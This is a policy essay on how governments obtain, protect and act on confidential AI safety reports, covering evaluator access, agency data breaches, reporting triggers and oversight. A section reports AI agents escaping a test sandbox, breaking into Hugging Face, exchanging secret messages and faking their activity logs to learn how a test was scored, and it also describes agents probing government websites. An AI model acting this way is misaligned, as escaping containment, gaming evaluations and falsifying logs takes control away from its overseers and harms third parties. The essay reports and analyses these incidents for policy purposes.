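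In his September essay, Amodei also acknowledged the weakness of reports that companies write about themselves. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but, he wrote, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Resident evaluators could do much to solve the problem that Dye identified, because if they can see which tests the company ran, they can tell a missing result from a test that never took place.

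Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that evaluators are meant to read safety material that the company can't make public, and then publish their conclusions. They shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic began giving a METR team access to such material in October.

On 5 November, METR published two assessments based on extensive access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

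The other assessment looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore knew roughly what was missing but had to trust METR's interpretation, and METR was itself unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

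METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) lost less to redaction. It covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Where redactions do matter, a law could require evaluators to send the unredacted report confidentially to a government agency. The agency could then check whether the evidence supported the published conclusions, without rivals seeing the redacted material.

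Gyges argues that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic because it lacks independence and staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. The November findings suggest that these ties don't stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic in public. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but the law gives those supervisors their access, so a bank can't revoke it.

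Legislation could give AI evaluators the same standing. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Democrats, whose leaders have called for an AI bill, will control both houses of Congress from January. The law would also need higher penalties. In the earlier example, a developer facing a $1 million fine would save $19 million by hiding the fault, even if an evaluator were certain to find it.

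## Whether governments can keep the information safe

Hackers have more to gain from breaking into an agency when developers give it more information, and secrecy clauses don't prevent hacking. Hackers have broken into several agencies that hold companies' confidential files, including some that now help run the federal testing of AI models.

### Unreleased earnings at the SEC

American companies file their financial reports through EDGAR, a system run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They can send a test filing first to check that EDGAR will accept it, and some put their real, unpublished earnings in the test. In 2016 a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, got past the login controls and copied test filings, according to a complaint the SEC (2019) announced. From May to October, traders who received the filings bought and sold shares ahead of at least 157 earnings releases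 and made at least $4.1 million. A court entered a default judgment against Ieremenko and one of the traders in 2021, the SEC later reported.

The SEC's technical staff found the flaw, fixed it and reported it to the Department of Homeland Security. But Jay Clayton, then the agency's chairman, heard of the intrusion only in August 2017, ten months after the last of those trades. He told the public that September, and said he believed the hackers had reached no personal data. He corrected this a week later in his *Testimony on "Examining the SEC's Agenda, Operations, and Budget"* (Clayton, 2017), because one test filing contained two people's social security numbers. A senator complained in *Senate Hearing 115-134* that the agency had not even told all of its commissioners.

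The SEC's investigators could identify the traders because share trades leave records, but a rival that copied a training method from a stolen AI filing would leave no such record. The companies had also given the SEC secrets it didn't need by putting real numbers in test filings, which work just as well with invented ones. A developer might also disclose more than necessary by attaching a full test log to an incident report that required only one paragraph.

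### Vaccine files and chemical plants

In 2020 hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency (EMA) while it was assessing the first COVID-19 vaccines. The EMA traced the breach to a single IT application, but the intruders reached company documents. Pfizer, BioNTech and Moderna confirmed that these included material from their vaccine submissions (RAPS, 2021). Unnamed sources told the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* that Russian intruders had access for more than a month, according to Engadget.

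Some of the files appeared online in January 2021, including confidential emails about the vaccines' evaluation. The EMA found that individual emails were genuine, but that the hackers had selected them from different people's accounts, combined them and added titles in a way that could undermine trust in vaccines. Some news outlets reported on the material. To prove what the original emails contained, an agency would have to publish more of the information it had promised to keep secret. Someone could mislead the public just as easily with a few lines from an AI test log.

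The information in the third case was more dangerous. For years CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, required chemical plants to describe their layouts, chemicals, weak points and security plans. On 23 January 2024 an intruder got into a remote-access device attached to the system that held these files. CISA noticed three days later and took the system offline. Its investigation found no sign that the intruder had moved beyond the device or copied any data (CISA, 2024). The files were encrypted, and the intruder couldn't reach the keys.

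CISA had prepared for a breach and detected this one quickly, but it didn't write to the companies until 20 June, almost five months later, so any plant that wanted to change its security arrangements lost that time. The files went back to 2007, and Congress had let the programme lapse six months before the intrusion.

CISA also held data on people whom plants had submitted for checks against a terrorist database. It had never had authority to collect their addresses, so it couldn't contact them directly and asked the companies to warn them. Collecting less data had reduced what a thief could take but made the victims harder to reach.

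### Export and investment regulators

Hackers attacked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export licensing agency, in 2006. CRN's *Chinese Hackers Hit Commerce Department* reports that BIS cut off its staff's internet access and had to replace hundreds of computers. Its files were worth stealing because makers of encryption hardware had to give BIS detailed designs to get an export licence, a requirement Schneier noted in *Bureau of Industry and Security Hacked*.

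A spokesman quoted in *Hackers Target Commerce Dept. Computers* said there was no evidence that the intruders had compromised any data. That was weak reassurance, because a Commerce Department official told Congress the next year that it was still unclear when the first breach happened or how long it lasted. TaoSecurity's *Initial Thoughts on Digital Security Hearing* (2007) argues that BIS could have dated the first contact if it had kept records of its network connections.

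The nearest parallel to a theft of merger filings is a breach at the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Chinese hackers broke into its office as part of a wider intrusion into the Treasury's unclassified systems, three officials told Lyngaas (*Chinese hackers breached US government office that assesses foreign investments*). The Treasury learned of the intrusion in December 2024 from BeyondTrust, a supplier whose cloud service the hackers had used to get in, SecurityWeek reports. Officials feared that China could gain useful intelligence by combining documents that were individually unclassified.

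The Treasury and CISA help run the federal framework for testing AI models, and BIS is in the same department as CAISI. These breaches are evidence about the agencies' unclassified systems, not their classified ones, but an incident report or a quarterly summary would probably be stored on an unclassified system.

### AI agents on government websites

AI models have begun to probe government systems. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with two SEC websites and with census data. It found no use of nonpublic SEC information (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). Transluce, a research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also made a crude, unsuccessful attempt to hack an Education Department site.

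Transluce also reported activity aimed at the Commerce Department and at state government sites in California, Illinois and New York, though it couldn't clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. Commerce and the three states receive information from AI developers or soon will. Nothing in the account suggests that an agent reached a confidential filing. But DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* that former officials and security experts had warned in August that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could let agents into federal networks by accident.

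An agency that receives these reports faces an unusual risk, because one developer's AI agents might break into its competitors' files without anyone at the company intending it. An agency that accepts reports through an online portal, as California does, could reduce the risk by moving each report to a system with no internet connection.

### Leaks that need no hacker

An official who leaves to work for an AI developer can reveal its rivals' secrets from memory. After two years of reading several developers' files, a government tester would remember which safeguards had failed and what fixed them. The Trade Secrets Act applies to someone "being an officer or employee" of the government, which may not cover what a person says after leaving. The developer whose secret was revealed could still sue under ordinary trade secret law, but it would have to show that its rival had used the secret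 rather than come up with the same idea itself. A law could make officials wait a year before joining a developer, but this would deter some of the specialists the agency most needs from working there, since a handful of companies offer most of the jobs they might want next.

Sharing a report creates more copies, and thieves can target the least secure one. A foreign government that receives a report also has its own courts and public records laws, which may not protect it as the first agency promised. The first agency could instead let other officials read the report on the agency's own system, but that would slow down a state trying to respond to an emergency.

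Enforcement can expose secrets. When the Justice Department sued KKR over its merger filings, it quoted the firm's internal documents in a public complaint. A judge can seal evidence or let only the lawyers see it, but American courts generally expect the evidence that decides a case to be public. It is reasonable to expose commercial secrets in order to enforce the law, but it would be reckless to expose a prompt that still defeated a model's safeguards. A 1980 law on classified evidence in criminal trials lets the government, with the judge's approval, substitute a summary for a secret document, and an AI law could allow the same.

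The press often learns what an agency wants to hide, as it did with the terms of the White House's unpublished August framework. Unnamed officials also revealed the breach of the foreign investment committee. Both leaks revealed matters that the government could have disclosed itself. An agency can make leaks of dangerous details less likely by letting fewer people read them, but fewer people can then spot mistakes.

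### What each protection costs the reviewer

After the EDGAR breach, Clayton told senators that the SEC did not want to take data from a planned database of share trades "unless we need it and can protect it", Markets Media reported. The Investment Company Institute (2019), which represents investment funds, similarly called sensitive data pooled at one agency "an inviting target". Its members would have to supply the data, so they had other reasons to want the agency to collect less. Even so, collecting less would limit what a thief could steal from the agency.

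| Protection | Effect on a theft from the agency | Cost to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries instead of files | The thief gets no logs, prompts or methods | Can't see what the company left out |
| Inspection at the company | The thief gets only the inspectors' notes | Takes longer, and makes it hard to compare companies' files |
| Testing through an interface | The thief can't copy the model | Can't examine the model's inner workings, and the developer may see the test questions |
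| Access logs | Investigators can tell when it began and what it reached | Very little, but someone has to read the logs |
| Later filing | The thief gets older, less valuable information | Less warning |
| Deletion dates | The thief gets fewer old files | Loses evidence of long-term patterns |

The SEC tried to protect sensitive data by collecting it later. A 2016 rule required investment funds to report their holdings within 30 days of the end of each month. The SEC kept two of every three reports secret because rivals could exploit fresh information about what a fund owned. In 2019 it changed the deadline in *Amendments to the Timing Requirements for Filing Reports on Form N-Port*. Funds must still compile the data within 30 days, but they keep it themselves and file all three monthly reports 60 days after the quarter ends, unless SEC staff demand the data sooner. For a quarter ending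 in March, January's holdings would reach the SEC at the end of May instead of early March.

The SEC receives as much information as before, but most of it is out of date by the time it arrives. The agency had acknowledged in 2016 that data would be less useful if it arrived later. Its staff can ask for records early, but they have to suspect a problem first.

An AI law could follow this model. A developer would write its full risk assessment on time, file a summary, and keep the rest ready for inspectors. The developer might rewrite the assessment after something went wrong. To prevent this, it could send the agency a cryptographic hash of the document on the day it finished writing. A hash is a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single word produces a different string, and the string doesn't reveal the text. Inspectors reading the assessment a year later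 would recompute the hash, and a match would show that nobody had altered the document, but not that the developer had written it honestly.

Reviewers who inspect documents on the company's premises can read the full text, but if they could take nothing away, they would find it harder to catch omissions the way the Antitrust Division did when it noticed that KKR's file was suspiciously thin. A government agency could partly reduce this problem by keeping an index of each developer's documents, with titles, dates and page counts.

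Deletion has a similar drawback. If the FDA had destroyed its old drug reviews, Turner and colleagues couldn't have corrected the record on antidepressants. Federal agencies generally need approval from the National Archives before they destroy records, so Congress should write any deletion date into the law. A sensible rule would have the agency delete the most dangerous attachments after reviewing them, keep its own conclusions, and require the developer to preserve the originals.

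### Why model weights need different handling

Stealing a model's weights gives a thief more than stealing a report about it, because the thief can then run the model on their own computers, train away its safeguards, and keep using it after the developer has withdrawn it. If a stolen report reveals a fault, the developer can fix it in its own version of the model, but not in a stolen copy.

Reports and model weights need different defences. An agency can keep a report encrypted and open it a few times a year, whereas a computer normally has to decrypt weights to run the model. But weights take much longer to send out because they are so large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. If a testing site limited its outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, sending the weights out would take about 93 days, long enough for someone to notice, while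 a one-megabyte report would take eight seconds. The limit wouldn't stop an insider with a portable drive, so the site would also have to control physical access to the machines.

Officials can do most of their tests without holding the weights, by sending questions to a model that runs on the developer's computers. This works less well when the questions are classified, because the developer could read them. Researchers also need more access than this if they want to study a model's internal workings or retrain it to see how dangerous it could become. For those tests, officials could work on isolated machines at the developer's site, with access logs like those the August framework reportedly requires. The developer would agree not to record their questions.

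### What an agency should and shouldn't store

Some information is too dangerous to collect in one place. Besides model weights, this includes prompts that still defeat a model's safeguards, a model's detailed instructions for making a weapon, and descriptions of how each developer protects its weights. A collection of those descriptions would resemble CISA's chemical plant files, because a single theft would reveal the whole industry's weak points. Inspectors should read this material at the company, and the agency should keep only their findings and a hash of each document. Officials who need the details to repair vulnerable systems could keep them on a classified network until the repair is finished.

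Much of the rest, such as computing budgets, release plans, test scores and board papers, is only commercially sensitive. A leak might cost the developer money or cause a scandal, but it would put few other people in danger. An agency should collect this material despite the risk, because comparing it across companies is one of the best ways to spot a misleading report. It should still encrypt anything that could move share prices until the news is public, or it could repeat the SEC's experience.

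The harm from a stolen training method is harder to classify. It might not be only commercial, because the method could help a foreign government build a dangerous model. But reviewers seldom need the method to judge what a finished model can do, so an agency loses little by not routinely asking for it.

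## What should trigger a report

Even an agency that guards its files well can learn only what the rules require or encourage developers to send. A law can require a report when a developer uses a certain amount of computing power, when tests show a certain capability, when the developer plans to release a model or use it in-house, or when something goes wrong. Each trigger leaves something unreported, and some are easier than others for a developer to apply in advance.

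| Trigger | Can the developer tell in advance? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Yes, before training starts | Smaller models that are just as dangerous |
| Measured capability | Only after testing the model | Abilities that nobody tested |
| Planned release | Yes | Models that the company uses only in-house |
| Planned internal use | Yes, if the law names specific steps | Accidents during earlier tests |
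| Incident | No | Dangers that have not yet caused an event, and events that nobody noticed |

### Computing power

A developer can estimate the computing power for a training run before it begins. For a typical language model, the number of operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the values the model learns) multiplied by the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but below the 10²⁶ that California, New York and Illinois use. Doubling the training data would put the model above both thresholds. Like the size thresholds in merger law, a computing threshold requires no judgement about harm.

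But computing power measures what went into a model, and developers keep learning to get the same abilities from less of it. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year. An ability that took 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 5 × 10²⁵ in 2027, half the states' threshold. A company could then build an equally dangerous model without having to report it to the states. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then cover more and more harmless models.

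The threshold works best for deciding which companies have to report, since a company needs to know whether it is covered before it hires compliance staff and sets up monitoring. It is less useful for deciding when they should report, because a model doesn't change in any particular way when its training reaches 10²⁶ operations.

### Measured capabilities

Test results are closer to what officials want to know. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, SB 53 requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, and lets them set several tiers. It does not require a separate report when a model crosses a threshold.

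A developer can't be sure before testing whether its model will cross a threshold, and the result depends on how hard the developer tries to get the model to succeed. Suppose a law required a report once a model could complete half of a set of hacking tasks. A model with a 10% chance of completing each task on any one attempt would complete about 10% of them if it tried each once. With 20 independent attempts at each task, it would complete about 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). The law would have to specify the number of attempts, as well as the tools and time allowed.

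A capability trigger also rewards companies that test less. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by combining two triggers. Companies would have to run specified tests on any model that passed the computing threshold, and a high score would require a full report. Even then, the tests would miss any ability that their designers had not thought of.

### Planned release and internal use

A company knows when it plans to release a model, so it can easily comply with a release trigger. It is harder to decide which updates should trigger a report. SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer sets its own criteria for what counts as substantial.

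Internal use has no obvious starting date, because engineers try out partly trained versions of a model long before other staff rely on it. A law could instead tie reports to steps that a developer takes deliberately and would know about in advance, such as connecting a model to the internet for the first time or letting it change training code without a person approving each change. Researchers might take these steps many times a month with slightly different versions, so the law should probably require one report per family of models.

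A panel of experts that advised California's governor in November 2026 suggested requiring developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Companies can measure this use continuously, and a sharp rise could trigger a fuller report on what the models were doing.

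### The break-in at Hugging Face

Incident reporting can reveal dangers that no one anticipated when setting thresholds, if the developer notices the event and the law's definition of an incident covers it. In July 2026, the definition in SB 53 did not cover the first widely known case of AI agents attacking another company on their own.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how OpenAI tested its models' hacking ability in an isolated environment, after switching off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, taking more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

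Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents had found a message board, where they left each other secret messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI thought they were looking for the answers to the test. METR, which investigated the attack, concluded that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test.

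Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own test days after Hugging Face had stopped it, and then disclosed its role. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities.

Much of the later detail came from an investigation that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out with OpenAI's permission. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The two organisations also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had responded. California therefore had no report of its own to compare with what OpenAI chose to reveal.

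### Which words excluded it

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services (OES), told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require harm that the attack did not cause. The clauses on stolen model weights and loss of control apply only if someone is injured, and nobody was. The clause on catastrophic risk requires actual harm from such a risk, a term the law reserves for mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage.

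The clause on deception comes closest, because it requires no injury. It covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, and faking activity logs looks like an example. The law's exception for evaluations, which KQED and Mission Local both point to, covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, so a court could well decide that the exception did not apply.

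Snow's conclusion has better support in the clause's final condition, which requires the deception to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could argue that breaking into a system to get information about a test falls far short of a billion-dollar disaster. A critic could reply that models that escape, falsify records and attack a third party's servers have shown many of the abilities such a disaster would require. The developer makes this judgement first, and it has an incentive to consider the risk small.

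State Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the July attack. The bill would have required reports of events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. It would probably have been easier to apply to the attack, although OpenAI could still have disputed how much the risk had increased.

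### What OpenAI asked for and what California has done

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

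The duty to monitor would matter most, because a company can't report what it doesn't notice. Extending the law to unreleased models would change less than it seems, since SB 53 already requires developers to report qualifying incidents from internal use. OpenAI's new definition of an incident, rather than this extension, would have made the July attack reportable, because the definition doesn't require injury or catastrophic risk.

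But that definition focuses on harm to outsiders, so it could miss agents that took over the developer's own computers. It would probably also miss a model that left its test environment and merely posted something on GitHub, as another unreleased OpenAI model had done.

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and lawmakers did not change the definition. Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September, asking for advice on widening the definition to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those developers had recently reported. The order could not amend the law. In November the expert panel recommended expanding incident reporting and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours.

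As of 5 December, these were still proposals. Legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "full incident reporting". New York shares California's definition, but its new office could require more reports without new legislation.

### Near misses and the risk of too many reports

A narrow definition that mostly requires harm to have occurred gives policymakers very little information until someone gets hurt. This creates a conflict in Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, which praises SB 53 for building rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms" but also expects the law's reports to give policymakers the information they need to improve the rules.

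OES makes a fair point that SB 53 shouldn't make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Suppose ten developers each reported 100 alarms a week from systems that monitor their agents, and two of the 1,000 alarms were serious. If the agency's staff could examine only 100 of these reports a week, chosen at random, they would find one serious case every five weeks on average, and nine in ten serious cases would go unread.

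The Frontier Model Forum would leave near misses to voluntary sharing, but the record in 2026 is not encouraging. According to Mission Local, agents apparently from OpenAI hijacked a German website in May, and the public learned of it only when Reuters reported it in September. OpenAI also detected irregular activity in May, which might have given officials early warning of the July attack if the company had told them and they had understood it.

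A law could identify the near misses that matter by what stopped them. If a model tried to leave its test environment and the developer's own controls blocked it as planned, the company could include the attempt in a quarterly count. The company would have to send a full report promptly if the model got out and only luck or an outsider prevented further harm. The July attack would clearly require a full report, because Hugging Face stopped it before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible.

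This test would still need exceptions, because a blocked attempt might deserve a full report if the model had found an entirely new way to deceive its monitors, and a trivial escape might not deserve one. Governments would also need to interpret the quarterly counts carefully, since a developer that improved its monitoring would report more attempts even if its models behaved no worse. Export regulators already let companies combine minor violations in one quarterly submission, which saves work for both companies and regulators.

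### What the agency does with a report

In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which is better known for responding to wildfires and earthquakes. It has at least one specialist in frontier AI policy, Michael Chen, who joined after helping write the Carnegie Endowment's November report on SB 53. The law requires OES to review developers' reports but doesn't say which to treat as urgent. Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

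OES could first ask whether the danger is continuing. If it is, the report should go straight to someone who can help contain it. If the danger has passed, the office should ask whether another company's models could cause the same problem. If they might, it should issue a warning quickly, even before anyone fully understands the cause. When the fault is limited to one developer's software, OES can investigate carefully before acting.

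The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted only hours, so neither a 15-day nor a 48-hour reporting deadline would have given California time to stop it. A report within 48 hours could still have helped other developers check their own test environments. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI's announcement.

SB 53 lets officials pass incident reports to other parts of government but doesn't mention other developers or the victims of an attack, which makes it awkward to warn them. OES could probably send out a general warning that described the danger without attaching the report. A law that expressly allowed this would be safer, and it could require officials to remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. A similar failure to pass on a warning led to aviation's confidential reporting system.

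The office also has to work out what it means when no reports arrive. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

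OES may receive no reports because nothing reportable has happened, because developers interpret the definition narrowly, or because they are ignoring the law. The state could require each developer to file a signed statement every quarter giving its number of incidents, even if there were none. A developer that knowingly filed a false statement that it had no incidents would risk breaking SB 53's ban on misleading statements, and the Attorney General would have a specific claim to investigate.

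Even a prompt and accurate report does little good if nobody can act on it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) recommends comprehensive emergency protocols for when people lose control of an AI system. OES has experience coordinating emergency services, but SB 53 gives it no power to make a developer shut down a model. The Attorney General can go to court, as he did against OpenAI in November, four months after the attack.

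The expert panel recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. Developers would also have to show that they can shut their models down. In his September order, Newsom had asked whether independent organisations could keep checking that this "kill switch" works. A switch at the developer's data centre would not stop a stolen copy running elsewhere, so the state would still need to hear about the theft before anyone used the weights to cause harm.

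A government power to shut down models could make developers more reluctant to report problems. Using it only against companies that refuse to act would reduce that fear. A developer would keep control of its model if it reported a problem and contained it, but would risk a shutdown order if it hid the problem and officials found out.

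## Who oversees the receiving agency

Officials who can read a developer's secrets and delay its models could use that power carelessly, or to help one company and hurt another. Confidentiality makes this misuse harder to notice. Congress, judges and inspectors can still look for it, but they need to know which rules the officials were supposed to follow.

### Secret filings and secret rules

Merger, drug and export regulators keep companies' filings confidential but publish the rules for handling them. In the earlier example, the public couldn't read what Alder told the FTC about buying Birch, but could look up which deals companies must report, how long the FTC has to review them, and when a merger is illegal. The main exception is the private letter export officials can use to restrict a single company, as they did with Anthropic in June.

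The White House also keeps the rules of its August 2026 framework secret. On the day it announced the framework, it would not say who had seen the document or when companies would use it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Protect Democracy's lawsuit produced 132 pages of government records in September, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). In October, two Democratic senators asked the administration how industry had influenced the text (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

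Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, accepts that the government may review powerful models before release and that some technical details should stay classified. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the test of a fair process is whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer these questions:

- What makes a model subject to review?
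- How long can the review last, and what happens when time runs out?
- Who gets early access to the model, and by what criteria?
- What can a developer do if it thinks a decision is wrong?
- What will the public be told, and when?

The executive order limits government access under the August framework to 30 days. That answers only part of one of these questions, and the public can't answer the rest. De Mooy notes that the staged release of GPT-5.6 left it unclear when the 30 days start, what justifies an extension and what happens when they end. A merger lawyer could answer most of the equivalent questions from the statute and the FTC's website.

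### How secret rules affect developers

If the FTC accuses a company of failing to report a merger, the company can argue that the deal fell below the reporting threshold, but an AI developer can't argue that officials misapplied a classified benchmark it has never seen. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out that most staff at AI labs have no security clearance, so the engineers who build a model may not be allowed to know which results would make it subject to review.

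Nobody outside the government can easily catch the NSA's mistakes either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement in which the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, with agencies keeping the final decision. These centres have cleared staff and secure facilities, and don't depend on developers' money. But many of them depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the NSA than of the developers.

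Secret rules also favour companies that have seen them. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions on the framework. If the framework requires special security for models under review, a company that read an early draft could start building that security months before a rival that learned of the requirement only when it submitted a model.

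Some developers of open models told Nolan they didn't know whether they could submit a model at all, and some argued customers might prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Others thought leaving open models out could help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. It is too early to tell which effect is larger.

Officials can also favour companies when they choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model. In August roughly 100 organisations had this access, according to De Mooy, but the government had published no selection criteria. A bank or software company that is chosen can use a new model to repair its systems weeks before a competitor. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

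### Retaliation and political favours

An official who can delay a model without giving reasons could use that power to punish its developer. The Center for American Progress notes that the Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February and had labelled it a "supply chain risk". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that this made it hard for outsiders to tell whether the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June for safety or to crush a company the administration disliked. There was no agreed threshold that could have settled the question.

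The Center for American Progress, a political opponent of the administration, also gives hypothetical examples of political favours. A president could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election but refuse it to the Democrats, or hold back a model while releasing one from a company in which the president's family had invested.

The concern extends beyond the president's opponents. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the administration seemed set to create something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's policy. The James Madison Institute, another free-market group, expects any administration that inherits a regulatory choke point to use it as a political tool.

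Officials could abuse the framework, though the evidence does not show that they have. Secret rules also make it hard for honest officials to defend themselves. If the Commerce Department had published a threshold before June, it could have shown that Anthropic's models crossed it.

### The case for keeping the rules private

An unnamed White House official said the government doesn't have to publicize a text just because it is unclassified. This explains little, and there are better arguments for secrecy.

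Published thresholds could help adversaries. A list of the hacking abilities that worry the NSA might show a foreign intelligence service where American systems are weak. A developer could also train its model to score just below the threshold while leaving it nearly as dangerous. These are good reasons to keep test questions and exact scores secret, but not to withhold everything. Export officials published the length of encryption key that required a licence while keeping their assessment methods classified, and De Mooy suggests that AI officials do the same with broad categories of capability. An adversary would also learn very little from review deadlines or appeal procedures.

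The other argument is that a model's abilities can change faster than an agency can write formal regulations, while a voluntary framework can change in a day if the companies agree. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending US House of Representatives bill, a change to the computing threshold could not take effect until at least 180 days after officials published the final rule. The bill would also let officials raise the threshold but not lower it, so they couldn't extend it to smaller models that had become dangerous.

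But the government can change a voluntary framework quickly without keeping it secret. It could post each new version online on the day it took effect, with classified details in a separate annex. The EU's Code of Practice is also voluntary, and anyone can read it.

### Should the agency that receives reports be able to stop a release?

A developer that reports a dangerous ability may worry more about what the agency will do with the report than about a leak. This is the main reason to separate the agency that receives reports from the one that can restrict models. Pilots report safety problems to NASA because it can't punish them. An AI agency with no power over releases could hear about doubts and near misses that a developer wouldn't mention to a licensing official. Separation would also make abuse harder, because an official who wanted to punish a company would need another agency to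 cooperate.

The case for letting the agency that receives reports also act on them is that a serious report needs a response. If the agency has to persuade another one to act, it may lose days while a danger spreads, and the second agency might lack the expertise to judge the report. Companies also take questions from merger, drug and export officials seriously because those officials can hold up something the company wants. All three older regimes therefore combine the two tasks, although the FTC needs a judge's order to stop a merger.

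Two bills pending in the US House of Representatives would separate the tasks. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would send developers' reports to the Commerce Department and bar federal, state and local governments from using them to regulate a developer or take enforcement action against it. A developer's opponents in a lawsuit couldn't use the report against it either, but they could still use evidence obtained elsewhere, so reporting an incident wouldn't make the developer immune.

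The other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous system, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, sponsors both bills.

An exception in the reporting bill weakens the separation by letting any agency use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety. Officials could plausibly rely on this exception to restrict a model. The bill therefore protects developers well against fines and lawsuits, but offers little protection against a delayed launch, which may cost them much more.

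That exception would be hard to remove, since a warning of imminent danger is useless if officials can't act on it, but officials could apply it more narrowly. A specialist office could receive all reports, use near misses only to learn from them, and pass on only reports of dangers that met a published standard. A different official would then decide whether to restrict the model, subject to review by a judge. Developers would know in advance which reports could lead to an order and would have less reason to hide minor incidents.

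The FRONTIER Act splits the tasks within the Department of Commerce. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports, and the Secretary would issue emergency orders. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but could ignore the advice. Under the text introduced in July, the Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary, so developers might see little difference between the two.

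### Which safeguards the older regimes have

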